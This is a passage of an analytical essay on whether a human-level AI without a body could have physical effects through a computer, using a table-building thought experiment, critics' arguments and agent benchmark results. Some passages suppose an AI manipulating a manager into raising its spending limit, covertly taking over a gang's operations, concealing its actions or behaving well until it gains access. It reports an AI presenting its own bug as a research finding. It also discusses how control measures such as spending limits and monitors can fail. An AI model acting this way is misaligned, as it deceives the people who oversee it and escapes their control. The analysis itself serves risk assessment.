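| Order timber, glue and screws | Skill and money | Stalls at the payment page |
| Unlock the workshop, unload the timber and build the table | Hands (the landlord's, the driver's and the joiner's) | No worse off than the woman |
| Check the work and argue about a wobbly leg | Skill, hands to rock the table, and standing to make a legal claim | Can study photographs and complain, but cannot sue |
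| Have the table delivered | Money, an address and hands (the courier's) | Stalls without money or an address |

The objection that an AI has no body is about the steps that need hands, which the woman doesn't do either. The AI falls behind her at the booking site, the lease and the payment pages, where she uses things it lacks. Greater intelligence would help with these steps only indirectly, for example by helping the AI earn money or persuade somebody to sign.

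Small changes in the AI's standing make a large difference to what it can do. With an email address and a prepaid card, it could order the timber, but it would probably have nowhere to send it. If a furniture company let the AI use its accounts and sign on its behalf, the AI could complete every step the woman can. It would then be doing the office manager's job, and the company would probably notice if it rented a workshop nobody had asked for.

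A stall also doesn't show that the AI couldn't get a table, since it rules out only one way of getting one. A competent planner without a lease would look for a joiner who already has a workshop, which removes the steps that require the most standing. It might also find a ready-made table close enough to the design, and buying that would be hardly more difficult than ordering the kettle.

An AI that had to avoid every request for identification would find unusual goods much harder to obtain than common ones, however well it planned. Thousands of joiners make tables, but few companies sell large quantities of a dangerous chemical, and those that do are more likely to ask who is buying and why.

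### Uneven ability

The workshop example assumed that the AI matched the woman at every skill. Real systems tend to have uneven abilities, and can beat experts at one task while failing at another that most people find easy. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "jagged" profile. Their clearest example is GPT-5, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since replaced. They scored it 57% overall, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

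The same paper warns that an AI could score 90% overall and still be unable to form long-term memories, which would severely limit what it could do. The paper compares a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power however good the others are. In the workshop, such an AI might write an excellent brief on Monday and forget by Thursday which joiner it had hired.

How much a missing ability lowers the total depends on how we average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models using different values of an exponent, p. For n component scores s₁ to sₙ, the general formula for this kind of average is

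Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which penalises low scores much more. An AI that scores 100% on nine components and 1% on the tenth has an ordinary average of about 90% but a geometric mean of about 63%. If any score is 0%, the geometric mean is 0%.

The lower figure is a fairer warning that something is badly wrong. But neither figure shows whether the AI could get a table built. That depends on whether the project needs the missing ability and whether the AI can work around it. An AI that keeps a written log of its dealings may never need to remember the joiner. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds like this "capability contortions" and argue that relying on a very long working memory in place of long-term storage becomes inefficient and eventually fails on tasks that need days or weeks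 of accumulated context. Even so, someone with a terrible memory can rent a workshop if she keeps a good diary, and a workaround that would be cheating in a test of the mind is acceptable when the question is only whether the table gets built.

The definitions also differ on how many failures they allow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that under Hendrycks and colleagues' approach an AI has to match people across the whole profile of abilities, so the uneven systems of 2025 did not pass. Morris and colleagues think an AI should have to pass a very high percentage of the tasks at a given level, but probably not 100%, because individual people are also inconsistent and we still call them generally intelligent. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues also don't think general intelligence has to be universal.

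Allowing a few failures is reasonable when deciding what to call a system, but it weakens the argument from equivalence, which depends on the AI matching the person at each task in the project. An AI could qualify as a Competent AGI and still be hopeless at haggling. If the joiner always opens with double the going rate, staying within budget may depend on that skill. The AI would then be human-level under the definition, but we would be wrong to predict that it could manage the project as well as the person.

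If a human-equivalent AI must match people at every skill, the first one would in practice be much better than a human at many of them, according to AI Impacts, because its last weakness would probably disappear long after it had overtaken people elsewhere. AI Impacts warns that predictions about human-level AI may therefore apply before any system technically qualifies. An AI that cannot haggle but finds flaws in software better than any expert would not qualify, yet it might have more remote influence than most people if it were connected to the software.

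## The view that intelligence without physical means has little power

An AI might find software flaws better than any expert, but it can do little with them unless somebody connects it to the software or acts on its reports. People who hold this view think most cases are similar, because what a mind can do depends mainly on its tools, helpers and position, and extra intelligence without any of these adds little.

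The best-known defenders of this view concede that an AI without a body could have some remote influence. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, accepts that an AI on a server could talk to people to get what it wants. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects. None of them would be surprised if an AI had goods delivered, but they deny that intelligence alone would give it much more power than that.

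### Hawking's cat

In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a conference talk, Cegłowski asks how Stephen Hawking would get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could learn everything about how cats behave and think of ways to persuade this one, but if the cat didn't want to get in, he could do nothing about it. Cegłowski expects some listeners to complain that he is exploiting a disability, and answers that an AI would also start out without a body and would have to talk to people. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeats the example approvingly.

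Cegłowski argues against Nick Bostrom's scenario, in which a superintelligence understands our emotions so well that it can talk people into giving it an internet connection or access to factories. The cat illustrates that understanding somebody doesn't guarantee control over them. A perfect model of the cat might predict that it will refuse, and one of a careful bank clerk might predict that no email will get her to open the account.

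The obvious reply is that Hawking could ask someone else to pick up the cat. An AI could do the same if it had somebody to ask, so the dispute is now about whether people would help it. Settling that requires evidence about how people behave.

The comparison is also weaker for a human-equivalent AI than for a superintelligence. Unlike a cat, a joiner can read an offer of payment. Cegłowski adds that a vastly superior mind might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat. That is possible, but it would not hinder an AI about as clever as the people it writes to.

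He then offers two examples that he considers stronger. Einstein, whom he describes as burly, could have used force on his cat, but this would have had nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat might have done quite well. In the 1930s, the Australian army sent soldiers in trucks with machine guns to kill emus that were bothering farmers. The birds scattered, and Cegłowski says they won.

These examples support his claim that intelligence often fails against an unwilling animal. However, they count against the idea that it fails for lack of a body, since the soldiers had bodies, trucks and machine guns. They lacked a method that worked on scattered birds, and intelligence can help find a better method. Cat owners, for instance, often learn to leave the carrier out for a few days with food in it.

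### Intelligence and its surroundings

Cegłowski also says that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries before they could make microchips again. They would be as intelligent as before, but would lack factories, suppliers and their colleagues' knowledge.

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for building neural networks, made a more general version of this argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the essay at length and answers it point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization that studies the risks of advanced AI.

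Chollet argues that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, and he rejects the picture of intelligence as a "brain in jar" that can become arbitrarily intelligent whatever its situation. A newborn human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days, because it has built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and moving eyes. Culture matters too, since according to Chollet, children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence.

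He also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence doesn't exist.

Yudkowsky replies that this average includes worlds nothing like ours, and he illustrates the point with a coin that may be biased. Suppose someone starts with no idea of the bias and then sees M heads and N tails. Laplace's rule of succession says that the probability of heads on the next flip is

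(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives a probability of heads of 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule has no advantage over a plain guess if the coin is fair, and it would be useless in a world where past flips carried no information about future ones. But it can learn any bias without knowing it in advance. Yudkowsky argues that the real world has enough regularities for a good learner to succeed in a very wide range of situations. People can function on the Moon, for example, although they did not evolve for it.

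He answers the octopus example similarly. People at a console could probably learn to control an octopus-like robot, just as they learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. As for culture, human Go players learn from older players and past games, and the program AlphaGo started from records of such games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and was far better than any human after three days.

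*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) also rejects the claim that intelligence needs a body. It argues that an intelligent system needs motivation and that its symbols must be grounded, or connected to the things they refer to.

These are good replies to the claim that a program without a body or a childhood couldn't learn, but they are less relevant to whether it could act on what it had learned. Yudkowsky himself says he knows of no major technical writer who thinks problem-solving can go on independently of the environment. Using Laplace's rule to predict a coin's flips doesn't affect the coin. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 73% of the time can make money from this only if somebody else will bet.

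Go also suited AlphaGo Zero unusually well, because the rules describe the whole game and a computer can play millions of real games without any contact with the outside world. An AI could not deduce from a set of rules that a particular joiner who promises a table by Friday usually finishes on Tuesday. It could learn this from reviews or from his previous customers, but otherwise it would have to hire him and wait. Much knowledge about physical work is similarly local, such as which workshop has a damp floor and which driver will carry a box upstairs.

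Still, an AI with an internet connection is much better off than the stranded chip designers, because it can read nearly all the textbooks they left behind and order parts from the factories they can't reach. The desert island comparison better fits an isolated system, or an AI that had to manage after everyone else had stopped working.

### Software and the machine that runs it

Michael Timothy Bennett gives a more formal argument in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024). A program is only a string of symbols, and its effects depend on the *interpreter*, the system that reads and executes those symbols.

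For example, suppose the program 1110 controls a small wheeled robot, where 1 means "go forward" and 0 means "stop". The robot rolls across the room and stops. If an engineer swaps the two meanings, the same program keeps the robot still for three steps and then moves it forward once. So we can't say how good the program is at crossing rooms until we know which robot will run it.

A program's score depends on the interpreter that runs it and the environment it runs in, as well as on the program itself. Bennett argues that theories of superintelligent software wrongly treat the score as a property of the program alone. He calls this mistake "computational dualism", after the old doctrine that mind and body are separate substances. He instead describes the software, the hardware and their surroundings as parts of a single system.

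Part of the answer comes from the theory of prediction. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction, which no real computer could carry out, that treats a sequence as more probable the shorter the program needed to produce it. Which programs are short depends on the computer, so Bennett's problem arises here too. But for any two universal computers u and v, meaning computers that can each imitate any other,

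|K_u(x) − K_v(x)| ≤ c,

where K_u(x) is the length of the shortest program that makes u print the sequence x, K_v(x) is the same for v, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on x. As MIRI notes, the choice of computer therefore has only a bounded effect on how many mistakes the method makes.

This offers limited reassurance, because the bound can be enormous and the result is about prediction rather than action. A predictor that guesses wrong still sees the next item and can continue, but an agent that has sent its whole budget to a fraudulent timber merchant may not be able to try again.

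Bennett's argument has limited force against an AI that uses ordinary computer interfaces, because people have already settled most of u and e. A click has the same effect on the shop's website whether a woman or a program makes it. Testers can also measure how well the AI works with the browser and email account it will actually use. His argument is a good reason to distrust a score from one arrangement as a guide to performance in another, such as a written exam score used to predict how well an AI will control a robot arm.

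Bennett also derives upper bounds on intelligent behaviour and concludes that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than theorists have supposed. But an AI could fall well short of an ideal superintelligence and still be much better than a competent office worker at getting things done from a desk.

### Dependence on people

Timothy B. Lee argues that machines depend on people. A data centre needs electricity, replacement parts and technicians to maintain it. If those technicians stopped coming to work, the AI would eventually stop running, however intelligent it was.

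Dependence on people is a serious obstacle for an AI trying to wipe out humanity, and the RAND team listed surviving without human support among the four things such an AI would need. It is a much smaller obstacle to lesser harms. A fraudster also depends on the electricity company, which supplies him because it doesn't know what he uses the electricity for. As with the off switch, dependence gives people control over an AI only if they notice the harm in time.

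Lee also claims that power comes more from relationships than from intelligence. A joiner who has worked with the same customer for ten years may start on her table before the deposit arrives, and may warn her that the timber she chose will warp. He would do neither for a stranger with a better design. An AI could build such a relationship by email, since the joiner may care more about prompt payment than about who is writing to him. But this would take years, however fast the AI could think.

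Technical brilliance has sometimes brought people little power. Richard Trevithick, a pioneer of the high-pressure steam engine, died poor. His work still had large physical effects because other people built and used such engines. An AI's designs could similarly change the physical world a great deal without giving the AI any say in how people used them.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and argue that the effects of AI depend on power rather than intelligence. Capability is what a system is able to do, and it can stay the same while power changes. If a bank freezes the account of the woman who ordered the kettle, she is as good at shopping as before but can no longer buy anything.

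Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is human history. People today are biologically very similar to their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference in power to knowledge, tools and technology.

Yudkowsky draws nearly the opposite lesson from comparing humans with chimpanzees, to whom he writes that we must seem to have almost supernatural control over our surroundings. He also points out that somebody in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew the relation between temperature and pressure that makes it work. A more capable mind might likewise find methods that we wouldn't think to guard against.

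The two comparisons are compatible. Chimpanzees couldn't build an air conditioner even if they had a factory, so intelligence matters. But a visitor to 1517 who understood the design perfectly couldn't build one either, because nobody could sell them a compressor. A human-equivalent AI today is in a better position than the visitor because, if someone lets it spend money, it can buy a compressor from a shop.

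Narayanan and Kapoor divide the fear of advanced AI into two claims, that greater capability leads to greater power and that greater power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They say that people who worry about superintelligence have little hope of keeping power from very capable systems, and so concentrate on alignment, which means making an AI's aims match those of the people responsible for it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the power AI systems have, so that greater capability does not lead to greater power.

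Many of the methods the essay proposes come from other kinds of engineering. Under the principle of "least privilege", a system gets only the access its task requires. A furniture company could give its purchasing AI a card that works only at timber merchants and has a low spending limit. Monitoring software could look for unusual orders, and an automatic circuit breaker could stop all purchases if spending passed a threshold. The essay doesn't recommend having a person approve every action, because this would remove much of the benefit of automation and the person would probably approve everything without looking.

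The essay also predicts that organisations will test AI systems on small jobs before trusting them with large ones. Its example is a robot that is told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible and considers stealing them. The robot's owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anybody put it in charge of something important.

Critics of this view can reply that capability is a way to get power. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out one version of this claim, then disputes the wider argument that superhuman AI would gradually come to control the future by accumulating power and resources. Anthony Aguirre says in the subtitle of his essay *Control Inversion* that superintelligent agents would "absorb power, not grant it".

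Both claims are about AI more capable than people, but a human-equivalent AI could do some of the same things on a smaller scale. As human employees sometimes do, the purchasing AI might find a merchant who sells other goods labeled as timber, or write the manager a convincing memo about raising the card's limit.

In answer to the memo, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They are unimpressed by experiments in which people lost nothing by agreeing with the AI, or lost only a £20 bonus that went to charity, because these reveal little about whether an AI could get someone to do something dangerous.

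Even if the prediction is right, an AI only as persuasive as a trained human would still persuade some people, as con artists do. And the manager who raises the limit may believe she is acting in her own interest, because she read in the memo that the company will save money.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI forecast *AI 2027*, has argued that evolution had no particular reason to make humans as good as possible at tasks such as forecasting, so AI could well surpass them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor respond that he has missed their point, because they count tools, including AI, as part of human ability. They compare an AI with people who use AI, and they expect improvements in AI to often help both.

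This comparison is reasonable for a bank with a fraud department and good software, but it is less reassuring for a joiner who has to decide whether to trust an email he reads on his phone.

The test on small jobs would catch the robot that steals paperclips, but it might not catch a system that behaves well until it has more access. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this possibility and acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They regard deception as an engineering problem and think AI can help solve it by improving detection. They may be right, but then the safety of the arrangement depends on how good the detection is as well as on the limit on the card.

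The *Guide* restates their thesis by saying that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems". An AI can't remove a card limit just by improving its own design, and this is the strongest point in favour of the third view. But such limits exist only where somebody sets and maintains them. The words "should be" are a recommendation, and the *Guide* itself describes the view as much a prescription as a prediction.

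*AI as Normal Technology* says companies face an "ever-present temptation" to let AI systems complete larger tasks from end to end, but it expects the risks to discourage them from giving up too much control. The essay does not cover military AI, where the equipment a system controls can include weapons. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response from 2026, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

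An AI can gain power without becoming more intelligent if people give it more permissions. Suppose a furniture company gives an AI a payment card with a limit that covers only a few planks. After six months without a mistake, the company raises the limit, then lets the AI choose new suppliers. A year later, it allows the AI to sign leases because the office manager has left. Each change saves somebody some work. By the end, the same program can rent a workshop, buy timber and hire a joiner.

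## What people and present AI systems achieve through a computer

Being allowed to rent a workshop helps a program only if it can complete the job. The argument from equivalence implies only that such a program could do as much as a person using the same computer, so the argument's importance depends on how much a person can do that way.

### Work that people can do from home

The best-known estimate, from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, is that Americans could do 37% of the country's jobs entirely from home (Dingel and Neiman, 2020, *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*).

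Dingel and Neiman (2020) used O*NET, a database of occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors. They excluded an entire occupation if surveys of it showed a feature that clearly rules out home working. Economics Observatory gives the examples of operating vehicles or equipment and mainly walking or running. Dingel and Neiman then counted the workers in the remaining occupations. The first version of the paper put their share at 34%, which was corrected after a reader pointed out a coding error.

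The remaining jobs account for 46% of American wages, so they pay about 45% more on average than the others. They make up a smaller share of employment in poorer countries.

The 37% is an estimate of the share of jobs that could be done from home. Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?* reports that Dingel and Neiman regard the figure as an upper bound, and that just over 5% of Americans actually worked from home before the pandemic.

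The figure overstates remote influence in one respect, because people who work from home still have hands and passports, and may have known their colleagues for years. It also leaves out some work that is done remotely. A site manager who has to walk around a building every morning would probably count as unable to work from home, even if she spends the afternoon ordering concrete by email.

More importantly, Dingel and Neiman counted jobs, not physical effects. A novelist and a purchasing manager each count as one job, but the purchasing manager can send forty lorries across the country in a morning. Many of the people who can work from home spend their days telling workers in the other 63% of jobs what to build, carry or repair. The estimate is therefore good evidence that a large part of a modern economy runs on instructions that somebody could send from home, but it doesn't measure how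 much any one sender can do.

### Leading from a distance

A few people have had very large effects through channels much narrower than those of an ordinary remote worker. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* mentions crime empires run from prison, and Brazil's Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC) is one of the clearest cases. Prisoners in the state of São Paulo founded the gang in 1993, and its leaders have directed much of its business from their cells through visitors, lawyers and smuggled mobile phones. In May 2006, after the authorities moved hundreds of members to a remote prison, the PCC organised riots in dozens of prisons and attacks on the police, and much of the city of São Paulo briefly shut down.

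The political scientists Benjamin Lessing and Graham Denyer Willis studied hundreds of documents seized from the gang for *Legitimacy in Criminal Governance* (2019). They found that its drug business supplied dealers on consignment, kept elaborate records of debts and misconduct, and used mostly non-violent punishments. Profits paid for benefits to members' families. A call from a cell could be short because the man who answered already knew whom to pay, what to record and how he would be punished if he didn't.

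The gang's founders knew each other from prison, so they did not build all this by telephone. A member on the street also has an unusual reason to obey the leaders, because he may well end up in a prison the gang controls. An AI that phoned in the same orders would have no such hold over him. It might do better if it took over the gang's accounts and phones while everyone thought the old leaders were still in charge, since much of the work is bookkeeping.

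Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin, is a better precedent for an AI that starts from nothing. Nakamoto posted the design to a cryptography mailing list in 2008, released the software in January 2009, and dealt with other developers only by email and forum posts before disappearing in 2011. Nobody has established who Nakamoto was, or whether the name belonged to one person. The project needed no bank, contract or passport, so it avoided every step where the AI in the workshop example got stuck.

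Bitcoin has had large physical effects. Companies have filled warehouses with machines that only mine bitcoins, and together these machines use about as much electricity as a medium-sized country. But other people bought the machines and paid the electricity bills because they hoped to make money. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's creator, could not tell them where to put a warehouse or when to turn it off, and had roughly the same influence over them as the steam engine pioneer Richard Trevithick had over later owners of steam engines.

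Nakamoto also seems to have mined about a million bitcoins, worth tens of billions of dollars at recent prices, and never spent them. So we can't tell how easily an anonymous person could have turned such a fortune into factories or laboratories, whose sellers would want to know who was buying. We also can't infer from one success how likely such a project is to succeed. Cryptographers had proposed several earlier forms of digital cash, and none of them spread as Bitcoin did.

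Political leaders are the third common precedent. Ruhollah Khomeini is a more useful example than a dictator who gives orders by telephone, because for years he had no army or government to command. The Shah's government expelled him from Iran in 1964. He spent most of the next fourteen years in Iraq, then a few months in a village near Paris. From there, his supporters spread his sermons by telephone and cassette tape. He flew home on 1 February 1979, and the Shah's last government fell ten days later.

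Khomeini reached his listeners through a channel that an AI could use today, but they knew him as a senior cleric whose arrest in 1963 had set off large protests. They copied the tapes on their own machines and passed them on through mosques that had existed for centuries. Millions of them also had their own reasons for wanting the Shah to leave. The same sermons from an unknown speaker would probably not have circulated.

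These cases are weak evidence about what a newcomer could do. The leaders in Brazil and Iran had gained their followers in person. Nakamoto had not, and ended up with no followers who took orders. An AI that a company has already put in charge of its purchasing is therefore closer to the gang leader with a phone than an equally clever AI that nobody has heard of is.

### Whole projects

The precedents involve exceptional people, but the argument from equivalence only requires an AI to match some reference person. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with ordinary professionals on 240 projects, mostly collected from freelancers who had already done them for pay. The projects include architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

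The AI receives the same client brief and files as the professional did. Three people then compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects on which the majority says yes.

The best system at launch in October 2025, an agent called Manus, scored 2.5%. Evaluators judged 46% of the AI deliverables to be poor quality and 36% to be incomplete. Some faults were basic, such as an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes.

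Newer models have done considerably better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also leads the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which doesn't list Fable 5's successors or GPT-6 Astra.

One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted it, leaving the builder to discover the problem.

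The 15.8% figure compares Fable 5 with a different person on each project, such as a jeweller's designer on one and an animator on the next, so it isn't the share of any one person's abilities that Fable 5 has. Few people could do both jobs, and most adults would probably score close to zero.

The index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client, working in a team, waiting for results or doing anything physical. Apart from the drawing, arranging remotely for someone to build a table consists mostly of such work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, say that the projects in this and two similar tests are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not imply full automation of a profession.

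### Errands across several programs

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test from the XLANG Lab, is closer to the work of someone who runs errands from a desk. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, and it has 31 imitation websites, including email and a bank. To claim travel expenses in one task, the agent must read the instructions, find receipts in the email account, match them to the bank statement, and look up missing employee details in an old report. A new email may change the claim halfway through, and the agent has to ask the user about evidence that doesn't fit.

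Opus 4.8, the best model in the paper, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the marks when graders counted partial progress. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% and earned 49.5%. None of the models compared by task length completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

The agents failed mostly because they forgot conditions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they could have asked, or didn't check the result. Few failures came from inaccurate clicking or bad code.

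The stricter score is usually the relevant one for physical effects, because a partly correct task often achieves nothing. An expense claim with one wrong account number won't reimburse the claimant, and a rental application that is 55% complete won't secure a workshop. Some partly correct work is still useful, such as a list of ten joiners with two wrong phone numbers.

Later models have much higher published scores on the same test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 72.6% for that model, and Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives 72.9% for Fable 5.1. These are probably partial scores, so the fair comparison is with 54.8%, not 20.6%. They indicate progress, but not how many errands the newer models finish.

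The gap between the two kinds of score is at least as wide on longer office projects. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test in which models work through thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts from projects lasting several weeks. Fable 5 did best, meeting every criterion on 3% of the tasks. Weaker models tended to miss whole files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details they could have found only by combining several sources.

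The research organisation Epoch AI tested the newest AI systems on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria for human employees, but that their work on every task would have been rejected or returned for revision if a colleague had submitted it. Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time and now does some of that work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test with the next generation of models, and again none met the standard.

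### Time horizons and research

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people needed. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means two hours of a person's work, which the model might do in five minutes.

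METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025). In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The latest figures therefore support the claim that horizons have grown very fast, but they are not reliable enough to give a precise number for the best models.

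It is also unclear whether tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI outside software. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that AI success did not fall for projects that take people longer. Current models finish some coding or digital art that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could write down quickly. In OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, longer tasks were much harder for AI. One likely reason is that its long tasks are chains of connected steps, whereas a long freelance project may just involve a lot of drawing.

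AI companies have the most experience with agents in their own research. OpenAI's agents now complete on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on figures that OpenAI released in November. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved.

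Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on more open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the two papers ended similarly. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that an agent can complete every technical step and still miss something an expert would insist on, such as a sensible choice of experiment.

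### Twenty steps in a row

Getting the table built might take twenty steps, from the first sketch to the delivery. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, all n of them succeed with probability

P = pⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a twenty-step task about 36% of the time. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 82% of the time. A user who watched the two agents each do one step would hardly notice the difference, but the second would finish more than twice as many of these tasks.

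The formula assumes that an error at any step ruins the project. People make errors constantly, and then notice that they have ordered the wrong screws and order the right ones. Let d be the probability that the agent notices an error, and r the probability that it then manages to repair it. The chance that a step comes out right in the end is

q = p + (1 − p)dr,

and the whole project succeeds with probability qⁿ. The table gives the results for twenty steps.

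| Success at first attempt, per step | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Four in five repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 36% | 67% |
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 82% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 96% |

Checking its work can help an agent as much as a large improvement in skill. An agent that gets 95% of steps right and fixes four out of five errors does as well as one that gets 99% right and fixes none.

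Current agents do little to recover from and repair their errors unless somebody makes them. In *OSWorld 2.0*, they spent less than 7% of their effort on this. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. The error was easy to repair, but GPT-6 Astra did not notice it and reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

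Developers can raise d by adding a second agent. For its latest results, the Center for AI Safety had a critic inspect each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. This improved the results, but an AI critic can share the weaknesses of the AI it checks. When the Center tried replacing its human evaluators with an automated judge, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans accepted 6.25%.

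The value of r depends mostly on the errand. An agent can correct a form before sending it and can usually return the wrong screws, but it can't easily recover a deposit from a fraudulent landlord or undo the offence caused by an insulting email to a joiner. In ordinary commerce, some people also correct others' errors as part of their job, such as a courier who writes to ask for a missing flat number. An agent that has to conceal what it is doing gets less of this help, because it may be unable to answer such questions.

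When a failed attempt does little harm, the agent can also try again. If each attempt has a 36% chance of success, three independent attempts give about a 74% chance of at least one success. This works for buying a kettle, which many shops sell, but not for goods that only one supplier has.

Real errors are not independent, however. An agent that misunderstands the errand at the start may get every later step wrong. In the extreme case, where an agent gets either all of the steps right or none of them, a 95% success rate per step means a 95% success rate overall. Repeated attempts are also less useful when errors are not independent, because an agent that misread the instructions once may misread them the same way again.

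OpenAI has published one figure on consistency. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the company's newest model answered 62.5% of the questions in a test on spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the model would answer about 91% correctly on a single attempt. More probably, it answers some questions correctly every time and others hardly ever.

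The same reasoning puts a long time horizon in perspective. Suppose, as the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025, that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each hour of work, measured by how long a person would take. An agent with a horizon of h hours then finishes a task of t hours with probability

P(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Suppose an AI system is equally likely to fail in each hour of work. With a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, it would finish a one-hour task about 96% of the time and a 120-hour project, or three working weeks, about once in 180 attempts. The flat results on the Remote Labor Index show that this model doesn't fit all kinds of work, but it is probably a better guide than the horizon alone for a chain of errands in which each depends on the last.

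### Which standard current systems meet

Current systems are already human-equivalent on narrow enough tasks. For example, Fable 5.1 makes basic charts well enough for Epoch to use them. Nothing in these tests suggests that the best agents would have much trouble ordering a kettle if given a card and an address, since the task takes a person a few minutes and the shop's website catches many possible mistakes.

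Present AI systems clearly fall short of the broader definitions, because clients turn down their work on most freelance projects. The Forecasting Research Institute's version of AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Amodei's powerful AI has to be better than the most capable people and work alone for weeks if necessary. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, less than the median professional charged.

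Competent AGI, which Morris and colleagues define as matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, is the most debatable case. The best models probably qualify if the tasks are questions or short pieces of code, but they do not qualify if the tasks are whole projects that a client will pay for. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* uses a similar definition, limited to intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. The article also notes that this definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

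No current AI system has been shown to match a competent professional from start to finish on tasks with many connected steps, so the argument from equivalence doesn't yet establish that an AI could do everything a remote worker could.

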